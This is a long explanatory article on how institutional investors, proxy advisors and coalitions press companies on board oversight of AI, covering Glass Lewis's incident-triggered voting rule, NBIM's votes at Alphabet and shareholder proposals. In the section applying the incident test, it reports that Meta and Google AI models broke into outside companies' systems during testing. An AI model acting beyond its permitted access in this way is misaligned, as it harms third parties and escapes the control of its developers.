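# Institutional investors and the oversight of AI: expectations, engagement, votes and the dispute over proxy advice

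## How shareholders vote and what proxy advisors say about AI

Institutional investors, such as pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and fund companies, invest large pools of money for other people. Together they own much of the stock market, so they part-own the companies that develop artificial intelligence and the far larger number that use it. A share in a listed company normally carries a vote, which shareholders cast at an annual meeting. They elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and supervises management, and they vote on executive pay and other matters. Some investors now use their position as shareholders to ask how a board supervises its company's AI, which can expose the business to risks such as copyright claims, biased decisions, fraud and security failures.

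An asset owner invests for its beneficiaries, as a pension fund does for its members. It often hires an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee, and the manager usually casts the votes attached to the shares. A nurse's pension fund may therefore own Microsoft shares without deciding how they are voted. Some companies also have dual-class shares, which give certain holders, usually the founders, more votes per share than everyone else. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has such shares, so its management can win a vote even when most outside shareholders oppose it.

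### From dialogue to the ballot

Stewardship is the use of an investor's voting rights and access to management to influence how a company operates. Its mildest tool is engagement, which is direct and usually private dialogue. An investor might ask which board committee oversees AI and whether any of its members understand the subject. If dialogue fails, the investor can make the disagreement public by filing a shareholder proposal, a resolution on which all shareholders vote. A vote against directors goes further because it threatens individual directors' seats. The voting adviser Glass Lewis describes much the same sequence in its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* on shareholder proposals. It prefers that shareholders generally leave day-to-day decisions to management, elect directors they trust, and hold those directors to account at the next election.

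Shareholder proposals in the United States depend on Rule 14a-8, a securities regulation that requires a company to put qualifying proposals on its own ballot, so the proponent does not have to pay for a separate campaign to reach other shareholders. A holding of as little as $2,000 can be enough to file. The company may exclude a proposal on several defined grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business operations. Most US proposals only request an action, so a board can lawfully ignore even a majority vote, whereas in most countries outside the US and Canada such votes bind the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed abolishing the rule in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

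Even when a shareholder vote is not binding, Glass Lewis expects the board to respond if support is high enough. Under its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* for US companies, a board should talk to shareholders and report on the outcome once a proposal has won about 30% support, and should take clear action after a majority. At companies with dual-class shares, Glass Lewis generally looks at the votes of outside shareholders on a one-share, one-vote basis, so it can expect a board to respond to a proposal even if the founders' votes defeated it.

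Few shareholders attend the meeting in person. Most send voting instructions, or proxies, and a large fund may have to do so for thousands of companies, many of which meet within the same few weeks of spring. Proxy advisors help by researching each ballot and recommending how to vote. DLA Piper's *ISS and Glass Lewis release benchmark policy updates for 2026* (2025) lists the subjects of these votes as director elections, executive pay, governance changes and shareholder proposals. The two largest advisors are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis covers more than 30,000 meetings a year, and its customers together manage over $40 trillion. It also runs a platform through which clients cast and record their votes.

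Each proxy advisor publishes a benchmark policy, the guidelines it uses to make recommendations for clients that have not chosen others. Clients can depart from the policy on any item, but it reaches many investors, and boards read it carefully.

### Glass Lewis's policy on AI

Glass Lewis added a section on board oversight of AI to its US guidelines for 2025 (Perkins Coie, *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*). The section applied to annual meetings from 1 January 2025 (Westcott, *Glass Lewis Releases 2025 U.S. Policy Updates*). The 2026 guidelines contain an expectation and a much narrower voting rule.

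Glass Lewis expects every company that develops AI or uses it in its operations to disclose clearly what role the board has in overseeing AI and how the company keeps its directors well informed on the subject. It also suggests that companies adopt internal frameworks that include "ethical considerations", and that boards fill gaps in their knowledge through training or by appointing directors with AI expertise. It leaves each company to decide whether the full board, a committee or particular directors oversee AI.

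Unless a material incident has occurred, Glass Lewis will generally not base a recommendation on a company's AI oversight or its disclosure of that oversight. If there is evidence that insufficient oversight or management of AI has caused "material harm to shareholders", Glass Lewis identifies the directors or committees in charge of AI risk and examines how the board responded and what it disclosed. If it finds the oversight, response or disclosure insufficient, it may recommend votes against the "appropriate directors".

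Other parts of the same guidelines are stricter than the AI test, which requires harm that has already happened. If a company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, does not explicitly disclose how its board oversees environmental and social issues, Glass Lewis will usually oppose the chair of its governance committee for that reason alone. It may also oppose directors when a company's mismanagement of a material environmental or social risk has only "threatened" shareholder value. Applying that standard to a near miss with AI would stretch the text, since AI oversight has its own section and threshold. One could still argue for it because Glass Lewis files AI proposals under social issues.

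The AI rule most resembles the one on cyber-attacks, which also applies only after an attack has significantly harmed shareholders. For cyber-attacks, however, the SEC has since 2023 required companies to report material incidents within days and to describe their board's oversight in the annual report. For AI, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee it. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* cites this recommendation as some of the little formal guidance available. A rule triggered by incidents works only if shareholders learn of them, and for AI that depends more on journalists and on what companies volunteer.

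Glass Lewis judges shareholder proposals about AI case by case. It weighs the request, what the company and its peers already disclose, and any lawsuits, fines or prominent controversies over the company's use of AI. The bar is lower than for a vote against a director, because a clear risk to shareholder value can be enough to support a proposal without proof of loss.

Glass Lewis told clients that it would publish new guidelines for the 2027 meetings in early October, with only limited revisions, according to *Glass Lewis Provides Update on Advisory Approach* (Lynn, 2026). The firm planned to replace its single policy in September 2027. An August overview by the law firm Weil, *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026* (2026), still listed an AI-related incident as the trigger for votes against directors.

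### The incident test applied to Meta and Google

Two events in the summer of 2026 show how much the test demands. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta model had got into a real company's systems. In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

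These were clearly incidents in a company's management of AI. It is less clear whether they were material, and harm is harder still to show. Glass Lewis counts harm to the shareholders of the company whose oversight is in question, here Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent. Damage to the companies whose systems the models entered would count only if it led to damages, fines or lost customers for Meta or Alphabet, or to a fall in their share price that someone could trace to the break-in. The loss would also have to be large for two of the most valuable companies in the world.

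Someone would then have to connect the loss to insufficient oversight or management of AI. An engineer's mistake in a test that followed sound rules would be weak evidence of that. Records showing that no director had ever asked how the company isolated its tests from the internet would be much stronger evidence. At Meta, at least, the responsible directors are easy to identify. According to Wenger, the company's 2025 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the meeting, assigns AI to the Privacy and Product Compliance Committee.

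The confirmed facts show only that the models got in, which is not enough to meet the test. The companies they broke into would fall under the cyber rule, which would require significant harm to those companies' own shareholders. Meta and Alphabet had already held their 2026 annual meetings when the reports appeared, so the break-ins could not count in a regular director election until 2027. By then, lawsuits or regulators may have attached a financial cost to them. A test of this kind lets investors punish a failure some months after the damage, but it doesn't help them act against a careless board whose company has so far avoided damage.

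### ISS: research without a rule

ISS has studied AI oversight, but its 2026 US benchmark policy has no AI-specific rule for director elections. In its 2025 policy survey, ISS asked clients and others whether companies should adopt a global framework for managing AI risk, such as the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* reports that 58% of investors thought it timely for companies engaged with AI to use such frameworks, while 84% of the other respondents considered it too early.

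With opinion so split, ISS made no policy change on the matter. The US changes it announced in November 2025 covered topics such as directors' pay and environmental and social proposals, according to Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025). They apply to meetings until the end of January 2027. Further updates take effect on 1 February (Duman, 2026, *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order*).

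### What investors want and what companies disclose

Glass Lewis supports its expectation of disclosure with investor surveys, which Wenger, its lead analyst for policy, summarises. In the 2024 survey, 65% of US investors said that all companies should clearly disclose their board's oversight of AI governance and AI ethics. In the same survey, 46% wanted the full board or a committee to be responsible for this oversight, and 49% wanted companies to write it into a committee charter or a similar document. In the 2025 survey, which asked how investors handle AI in practice, 67% of US investors said they evaluate AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy on AI.

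These are the views of investors who chose to answer, and Wenger does not report how many did. Glass Lewis also has a commercial interest in the market it surveyed, because investors who assess AI one company at a time need research on each company, which it sells. That interest grew in September 2026, when it merged with Clarity AI. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026) describes the deal as combining voting research with sustainability data and AI. None of this makes the figures wrong, but the 65% is best read as a sign that disclosure is a popular request among engaged investors. It does not show how many would vote against a director who refused it.

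Company disclosures are easier to check. Glass Lewis read the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, an index of 100 very large US companies. For *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), ISS searched the public disclosures of a far broader group.

| | Glass Lewis | ISS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | S&P 100 | 3,048 in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 |
| Date of data | 2025 | January 2026 |
| Board oversight of AI disclosed | 54% | 8% |
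| AI policy disclosed | 45% | 9% |
| At least one director with AI skills | no overall figure | 16% |

Only 28% of the S&P 100 had both board oversight and an AI policy, which implies that 29% had neither. Where a board did oversee AI, 63% of companies assigned the work to a committee, most often audit or technology, and the rest kept it with the full board. The gap between 54% and 8% mostly reflects company size, though the two firms may also have counted differently. If they counted alike, only about 6% of companies outside the S&P 100 disclosed any board oversight of AI. ISS also found that having a director with AI skills does not guarantee a written policy, even in the sectors where both are most common. When a filing doesn't mention board oversight of AI, shareholders can't tell whether the board is overseeing it.

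Wenger compares three companies more closely. Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor, kept primary oversight of AI with its full board, divided some aspects among three committees, and was the only one to name directors with AI expertise. Citigroup assigned AI oversight to its technology committee and trained its directors in AI. Meta named a responsible committee and described AI risks in its annual report, but its proxy statement did not mention directors' AI skills or training, although most of its products use AI. Shareholders filed several AI proposals at Meta and none at Lockheed, and Wenger suggests that Lockheed's good disclosure may have deterred them. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because ISS Governance finds that AI proposals cluster at large technology and e-commerce companies, so a defence contractor might have received none whatever it disclosed.

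## What large asset owners and managers expect, and how they apply it

Some large investors write their own expectations on AI instead of relying on a proxy advisor's policy. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund, has one of the more detailed sets. The fund holds 20.8 trillion kroner (€1.9 trillion), according to IPE (2026), a trade publication for pension investors. Since 2021 NBIM has published its votes five days before each shareholder meeting, often with a reason, so outsiders can compare what it expects with how it votes.

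### NBIM's view on responsible AI

NBIM published its view on AI in August 2023 under the names of its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, its chief governance and compliance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, and their corporate governance team. They hold the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. They expect directors' expertise to match the company's exposure to AI, so a bank that approves loans with AI would need more AI expertise on its board than a manufacturer that drafts emails with it. The board should also oversee the company's AI policies, which should follow international standards such as the OECD's AI Principles.

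NBIM also expects companies to be able to explain their AI systems, including how they designed, trained and tested them. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content, and they should have access to a remedy when an AI-assisted decision affects them badly. Auditors and regulators should receive enough information to verify a system themselves.

NBIM wants companies to consider harm to people and society, as well as to the business, when they manage AI risks. It expects them to work out what would happen if a system failed and to add controls where the harm could be severe. NBIM believes outsiders should verify and regularly audit AI systems and the processes for managing their risks. Glass Lewis's AI policy mostly covers what the board does and what its directors know, whereas NBIM's expectations extend to the systems themselves.

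NBIM places the heaviest responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems, and wants every company's effort to be proportionate to its potential impact. That wording leaves NBIM a lot of discretion. The view sets no deadline or audit schedule, and a company can't tell from it when NBIM would vote against the board.

NBIM also supports comprehensive regulation of AI, even though rules cost companies money. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue that regulation would make markets more predictable, settle who is liable when AI causes harm, and set clear safety standards. They connect this to NBIM's position as a long-term, diversified investor. Someone who owned only Alphabet might profit from a product that made fraud easier, but NBIM also owns shares in banks that would bear the losses. Regulation also helps a diversified owner because, without it, a company that pays for safety can lose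 business to a less careful rival.

The argument has limits, because an invasion of privacy may hurt many people without reducing a listed company's profits, and badly designed rules would cost the same diversified portfolio money. NBIM has also done little visible lobbying for AI rules. In 2025 it answered 34 public consultations, whose subjects it lists as corporate reporting, governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature disclosure.

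### AI in NBIM's meetings and votes in 2025

There is little evidence of dialogue about AI. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* records 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies, and governance or sustainability came up in 1,498 of the meetings. The count by topic includes 863 meetings on capital management, 422 on climate change and 16 on data privacy, but it has no category for AI. NBIM may have discussed AI under "other governance topics" (319 meetings) or "other social topics" (150), but without a separate category, outsiders can't measure how often it raises its AI expectations or whether companies act on them.

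Most of the report's discussion of AI is about NBIM's own use of it. In 2025 NBIM began using large language models to screen every company, on the day it entered the equity portfolio, for signs of problems such as forced labour or fraud. Staff review the findings before selling anything.

NBIM backed 73 shareholder proposals on sustainability in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, IPE reported. The category includes social issues such as AI. Fewer proposals reached the ballot, 316 compared with 472 a year earlier, and NBIM supported a smaller share of them, 23% instead of 34%. At the 2024 rate it would have backed about 107, so the shorter ballot accounts for roughly 53 of the 87-proposal drop and the lower rate for the other 34. NBIM blames declining quality and describes many of the proposals as misdirected or immaterial, but it does not publish a quality score that would let others test this.

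### Six votes at Alphabet

NBIM could apply its view in several votes at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026. The table shows how NBIM voted on the proposals about AI, AI's energy and water use, and customer data. The results come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Insiders hold almost all of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and 58.9% of all votes. The last column estimates support among other shareholders by assuming that all Class B shareholders voted with the board.

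| Item | Request | NBIM's vote | Support | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Report on meeting emissions goals as AI raises energy demand | Against | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| 6 | Report on whether water policies fit AI development | Against | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 11 | Report on customer data privacy risks | For | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| 12 | Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% | 11.5% |
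| 13 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| 14 | Report on improper use of external data to develop AI | Against | 12.2% | 37.6% |

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) gave the same rationale for both items it supported. It said a board should account for material sustainability risks and the wider consequences of the company's products. Where disclosure falls short of what NBIM needs as an investor, it will consider a well-founded proposal for "reasonable disclosure", but not one that imposes a strategy or prescribes detailed methods. Its rationale for each of items 5, 6, 12 and 14 was that Alphabet did not appear to have "significant gaps" in how it managed or reported the risk.

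Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) backs a request for reasonable disclosure if it sees a gap in how a company handles a material risk. It opposes a proposal if it sees no gap, if the risk is immaterial or if the proponent dictates the method. At Alphabet, it rejected two further proposals as immaterial, including one on viewpoint diversity. It rejected none there as too prescriptive. At another company, it opposed a request for a report on AI in oil and gas production because it considered the subject immaterial.

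Item 12 specified which board committee should oversee AI. In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the directors called "prescriptive charter updates unnecessary" and argued that the full board already oversaw AI, with help from a Risk and Compliance Committee set up in October 2025. NBIM voted against the proposal because it found no gap in oversight, rather than because the proposal was prescriptive. That vote is consistent with its 2023 view, which requires an accountable board but doesn't specify a committee. Few other investors supported the proposal. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) attributes the low vote to reluctance to override a board without a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and perhaps to worry about overloaded audit committees.

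The different votes on items 13 and 14 are harder to explain. Vancity Investment Management, which filed item 13, cited lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI and an audit in which Google's Gemini model spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. Alphabet answered that its own testers had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find weaknesses, and that it worked with independent evaluators. NBIM's 2023 view mentions both misinformation and independent verification, so a vote for an outside assessment fits that view.

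Under the same view, companies should explain how they trained their systems, which would have been a reason to support item 14 too. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, had asked for a report on risks such as training AI on copyrighted work or personal information. Alphabet replied that it tracked the origin and use of data for all its AI systems and let publishers opt out of AI training. NBIM may have found that answer sufficient, but it gave only a standard rationale that doesn't mention it. A board relying on the published rationales alone would struggle to learn why NBIM judged its disclosure adequate on one subject but not the other.

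Among the AI proposals, item 14 also won the most support from outside shareholders. Glass Lewis generally discounts founders' extra votes, so if the 37.6% estimate is about right, support passed the level of roughly 30% at which it expects a board to respond. NBIM therefore voted differently from a large minority of its fellow investors. It also voted for all ten of Alphabet's directors, despite disagreeing with the board over items 11 and 13.

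### The argument over item 11

Item 11 drew the most public argument. Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, asked Alphabet to report on the risks from gaps in its oversight of data that passes through Google Services and Google Cloud. Zevin wanted the report to cover how those gaps could help governments carry out surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting.

In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), a public appeal to other shareholders, Zevin Asset Management says that Alphabet provides cloud and AI services for military, security and border work, where an error or misuse can kill people. Its examples include US immigration enforcement, Project Maven (a Pentagon programme that analyses drone and satellite images) and Project Nimbus (a cloud contract with the Israeli government). Once a government is using these tools, Alphabet may be unable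 to see how, and the contract may not let the company intervene. In February 2025 Alphabet dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain surveillance technologies. Investors therefore depend more on its contracts and internal reviews, but Alphabet does not disclose what would send a high-risk contract to the board.

Zevin's evidence of financial harm is weaker than its evidence that Alphabet has poor visibility into how customers use its tools. It cites a €50 million fine in France and a US jury award of about $426 million, but both concerned Google's own handling of user data, not a government customer's misuse of its cloud. The larger sum is only about 0.3% of Alphabet's 2025 net income of $132.2 billion. Zevin's argument is strongest on control, since a company that can't see how customers use its tools can't estimate its own exposure.

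Kamil Zabielski, head of sustainable investments at Storebrand Asset Management, another backer, said that poor management of human rights risks could have legal, regulatory and reputational consequences that reduce long-term value (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The more than 40 investors in the coalition managed $1.15 trillion between them but owned only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company, so NBIM's support mattered to them.

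Alphabet told shareholders that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and that its disclosures were meaningful. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, and JLens, an affiliated investment adviser, objected that Project Nimbus was the only government contract in the proposal, which they called a double standard against Israel (ADL and JLens, 2026). They also warned that government customers might hesitate to sign with Google if shareholders could reopen a contract under political pressure. ISS and Glass Lewis also recommended voting against the proposal.

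ADL and JLens are right about the proposal's text, which names no other government contract. Their objection applies less well to the wider campaign, because in its appeal Zevin discusses American agencies and Saudi Arabia at some length and describes the request as neutral between jurisdictions. The commercial warning is plausible, but a report that leaves out proprietary information would not by itself reopen any contract.

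Item 11 failed with 6.03% of the vote, according to the investor network PRI. A similar proposal received about 4.5% in 2025. The founders' votes guaranteed that Item 11 would fail, but even the estimate that excludes Class B shares shows less than a fifth in favor.

Politics at home may also have influenced NBIM. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) reports that NBIM supported every shareholder proposal at the software company Palantir that June, and links this to closer scrutiny from the Norwegian public. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded that in late 2025 NBIM had opposed a proposal at Microsoft prompted by the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. NBIM's gap rule could explain the difference. Microsoft had already investigated and disabled some of the software involved, which suggests that it could detect misuse and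 act on it. Zevin complained that Alphabet had not shown it could do either.

### BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street

The largest US asset managers have not publicly set the same expectations as NBIM, though they are as diversified and the same reasoning could lead them there. Majority Action, which campaigns for more active stewardship, reported in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) that none of the 25 largest US managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, explicitly mentioned AI in its voting policy. Without an AI-specific voting rule, they have to judge a failure of AI oversight under their general policies on boards and risk.

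BlackRock comes closest to addressing AI oversight in its guidance on dialogue with companies. BlackRock (2026) lists AI among the "mega forces" changing the business environment, and finds it helpful when company leaders explain how they have adapted their plans. Its engagement priorities also include board quality, which it defines partly as having directors whose professional characteristics are relevant to the business. BlackRock could use that priority to ask an AI developer about its directors' technical knowledge. The guidance is much less specific than NBIM's request for independent audits.

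BlackRock similarly defers to boards when it votes. It supported about 90% of director elections worldwide in 2025. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) reports that BlackRock opposed the rest mainly over independence, board composition, overcommitted directors and executive pay, and does not list AI oversight among the main reasons.

Alphabet's results also show that at least 48% of BlackRock's votes did not go to item 6, the proposal on AI and water. BlackRock held 2.5% of Alphabet's voting power, or about 355 million votes, and the proposal received only 185 million votes in total. NBIM opposed the same item, so the two investors were not far apart on it, despite their different published positions.

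### The SEC staff's February 2025 guidance

US securities rules give the biggest managers a reason to speak cautiously. An investor with more than 5% of a class of a company's voting shares must report the holding to the SEC. If it does not seek to influence control of the company, it can use a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file the more demanding Schedule 13D, which would be a heavy burden for an index manager with large stakes in many companies.

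In February 2025 SEC staff took a stricter view of who may use the short form. An investor can still explain its opinions and how they inform its votes, but it may lose the short form if it pressures management to make a specific change, for example by making its support for directors conditional on that change. The threshold matters at Alphabet, where BlackRock's 2.5% of the votes works out at about 6% of the Class A shares.

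BlackRock changed its language in response. In its 2026 guidelines, it affirms that it complies with the guidance and does not engage with companies to influence control, according to *BlackRock's 2026 Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers. Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues, in *BlackRock Investment Stewardship's Updated Guidelines*, found that the wording is more neutral throughout, to avoid any impression of influencing company decisions, but that the core voting policies have not changed significantly. Governance Intelligence reports that BlackRock disclaims any role in setting company strategy and focuses on board oversight and material risks.

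For AI, the guidance mostly restricts what a manager can say before a vote. BlackRock can ask directors how they supervise AI and vote against them if the answer is poor, but it can't safely tell them in advance that its vote depends on whether the company publishes an AI policy. That weakens private dialogue, because a board is more likely to act when it knows how the investor will vote if it refuses. NBIM often has more freedom because its stakes are smaller. It held 1.35% of Microsoft, for example, well below the reporting threshold.

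### Legal and General, and the pension funds with voting rules

Legal and General (L&G), a large British manager, is much more explicit than its American counterparts. Majority Action compares L&G's published expectations with NBIM's and finds much in common, including risk assessments throughout a product's life, independent audits and extra safeguards for high-risk systems. L&G is more specific than NBIM about the board. It wants companies to name a director or committee responsible for AI risk and strategy, and to train the board at least once a year on AI risks specific to the business. Shareholders can check both from a company's disclosures, which is harder with NBIM's standard of proportionate expertise. Like NBIM, L&G sets out these expectations in a separate document from its voting policy.

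A few smaller asset owners have gone further and written AI into their voting rules. The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System may oppose directors when poor AI oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders". Its wording follows Glass Lewis's policy almost line by line. Vermont's pension commission has a similar test, so both share that policy's weakness of acting only after a loss.

Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, will consider voting against the responsible director if there is evidence of "egregious social impact" together with inadequate governance of AI. It would not need to prove that shareholders had lost money, a requirement that was the main obstacle to applying Glass Lewis's criterion to the break-ins by Meta's and Google's models. Railpen would still have to decide whether a break-in during a test was "egregious", a term its policy doesn't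 define.

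## Collective pressure: company dialogue, proposals and vote results

Few investors own enough of a large technology company to put pressure on its board alone, so many act together. One such group, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, is built around joint dialogue with companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their contribution to the United Nations' development goals, launched it in September 2022.

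### How the coalition works

The World Benchmarking Alliance supplies the data, and investors conduct most of the dialogue with companies. The alliance's Digital Inclusion Benchmark covers 200 large hardware, telecoms, software and IT companies and shows whether each has published AI principles and how it compares with its peers. Small groups of investors then approach selected companies, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). They usually go through a company's investor relations department, which can give them access to the company's AI specialists or withhold it.

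The asset managers Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International lead the investor side. Members meet every quarter and can check the progress of each dialogue on a shared platform. Membership is free and also open to civil society groups, 14 of which have joined, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*.

At first the coalition only asked companies to publish AI principles. Since February 2024 it has made four requests:

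- publish principles for developing, buying and using AI;
- set up strong oversight of AI, preferably with board-level responsibility and a body that can veto or change a product;
- show how the principles work in practice, for example through case studies or the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail;
- assess how AI could affect people's human rights, especially in high-risk uses, and publish a summary.

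By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion. Of the 44 companies it first approached, 19 published their first AI principles within about a year and a half. Across both phases, 52 of 76 companies responded and 31 agreed to a meeting. Agreement to meet is the better measure of dialogue, because the World Benchmarking Alliance counts a bare acknowledgement as a response. Alphabet and Amazon are among the 52 that responded, although neither gave more than a cursory reply in the second phase.

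Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively, and it gave investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. Apple, Meta and Nvidia answered the alliance's benchmark researchers but not the investors. They may be more comfortable correcting public data about themselves than explaining their practices to shareholders in private. Smaller companies were easier to reach. Sixteen of 20 hardware companies and 15 of 20 telecoms companies responded, compared with 10 of 17 software companies.

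Some companies disputed that the requests applied to them. One semiconductor company said its role was to make efficient, reliable hardware for the companies that develop the algorithms. Others said they used too little AI in their own operations to warrant a public commitment. That is a reasonable argument against asking every company for the same policy, but a poor reason for a major AI developer to refuse a meeting.

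### Evidence that the coalition changed disclosure

The alliance argues that dialogue has made companies more transparent. It found a correlation between being approached by investors and publishing new principles. Some companies also told it privately that the coalition had prompted or accelerated their decision, but the alliance doesn't name them or say how many there were. It also doesn't report how many similar companies published principles without hearing from investors, so it is hard to know how impressive 19 out of 44 is.

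Companies had other reasons to publish AI principles at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The number of companies in the benchmark with AI principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 71 in September 2024, but the benchmark also grew from 100 companies to 200, so the share rose from 14% to about 36%. Among the original 100 companies, 15 had principles in 2021 and 30 by early 2023. The larger sample does not explain that increase, but the coalition had been contacting companies for only a few months by then.

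AI principles are the easiest thing for a company to publish, and the alliance calls them a "safe" disclosure. A company can publish principles or talk to investors without doing both. Nvidia introduced a detailed AI policy but did not respond to the coalition, while the chip companies TSMC, ASML, Broadcom and SK Hynix responded but had not published core AI principles.

Companies' record on the harder requests is mixed. The number with a formal AI governance structure, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. Over the same period, the share of published principles that mention human rights fell from 60% to 53%, but the number that mention them rose from about 31 to 38 because more companies had principles. Assessments of AI's effects on human rights remain rare, and Microsoft is the only platform company to have published detailed findings from one.

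Microsoft's assessment is easier to trace to investors. A group of shareholders raised concerns that government agencies were using some of its products in human rights abuses. The company agreed to an independent assessment, hired experts at the law firm Foley Hoag to carry it out, and published the result. Action that follows a specific request is much better evidence of influence than a rising count of AI principles. But the World Benchmarking Alliance presents the assessment as an example of good practice and does not credit it to the coalition.

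### Assets managed and shares held

Investor groups often advertise the total assets their members manage, but that figure can greatly overstate their leverage over any one company because it includes bonds, property and shares in thousands of other businesses. For example, Jessop of Reuters counted 42 organisations and 14 individuals backing the campaign for item 11, the customer data proposal at Alphabet. They had only about 0.2% of their combined $1.15 trillion in Alphabet shares, which gave them 0.05% of the company.

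The campaign's share of the vote was just as small. Alphabet was worth roughly $4.4 trillion at the time, according to Nolan, so the backers' $2.2 billion stake came to about 6 million shares. Even if every share carried a vote, they would account for less than 1% of the 744 million votes item 11 received. Nearly all its support therefore came from shareholders outside the group, including NBIM. A coalition like this one has influence mainly if it persuades much larger shareholders.

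The AI coalition's $11.3 trillion figure should be treated with the same caution. If its members held the same share of their assets in Alphabet as the backers of item 11, they would own about 0.5% of the company. If they held 2% of their assets in Alphabet, which is possible for large managers such as Amundi, they would own about 5%. The coalition does not publish the holdings needed to calculate the actual stake, and some of its members' clients may keep the right to vote their own shares.

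In December 2025, the alliance recommended that investors do more to escalate when companies stay silent, including by filing shareholder proposals. Three coalition members, Zevin Asset Management, Vancity and SHARE, filed proposals at Alphabet for the 2026 meeting, for themselves or for clients.

### Proposals that end in agreements

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a US coalition of faith-based and other investors, has long experience with this kind of escalation. Its members file a proposal when dialogue stalls. The company often contacts them to negotiate, and if it accepts their main requests, they withdraw the proposal before the vote. ICCR's *2026 Proxy Season Recap* (2026) gives the outcomes of the 436 proposals, on all subjects, that its members filed for 2026.

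| Outcome | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Went to a vote | 256 | 59% |
| Excluded by the company without an SEC staff ruling | 97 | 22% |
| Withdrawn after an agreement | 58 | 13% |
| Withdrawn for other reasons | 15 | 3% |
| Awaiting a result | 10 | 2% |

At least two of the 58 agreements concerned AI. CVS Health, a US pharmacy and health insurance company, agreed to disclose more about AI and to do more to ensure that its board had enough expertise in AI and cybersecurity. Open MIC, a non-profit that campaigns on technology companies, had led the proposal to CVS. Equifax, which sells consumer data to lenders, employers and landlords, agreed with the Nathan Cummings Foundation to disclose the risks and opportunities of using AI, including how it governs the technology and how the technology affects people.

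These agreements match much of what investors ask for in their published expectations, and the proponents got them without a vote. But the wording is loose. "Additional steps" could mean appointing a director with technical experience or holding a short training session, and ICCR's summary gives no deadlines. Shareholders can better judge the commitments when the companies publish their next proxy statements.

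Both companies mainly use AI in another business, and may have found it easy to explain how. The largest AI developers have more to disclose, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta can defeat any proposal. Agreements also make vote results look worse than the whole record of proposals, because the proposals that companies accept do not go to a vote and those that boards were prepared to fight do.

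Support across the 256 votes averaged 27.4%, up from 20.2% a year earlier, but the average is a poor guide to opinion on AI. ICCR attributes the increase mainly to governance proposals, which made up 255 of the 436 filings. One member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of them.

### The change in SEC staff practice

The 97 exclusions followed a change at the SEC. Previously, a company that wanted to leave a proposal off its ballot sent SEC staff its legal reasons. The shareholder could reply, and the staff then said whether they agreed with the company. On 17 November 2025, the staff announced they would stop giving their view on most such requests for the 2026 season.

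A company could still ask the SEC staff for a letter, but the letter meant much less. The staff told Amazon they would "not object" to the exclusion of seven proposals, relying only on the company's own lawyers, according to Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. Shareholders who wanted a neutral review of the company's argument now had to go to court. Some ICCR members did, but a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC.

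The change had a large effect at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed with it on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none appeared on the printed ballot. Glass Lewis points out that the change did not make every company more aggressive. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, and Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

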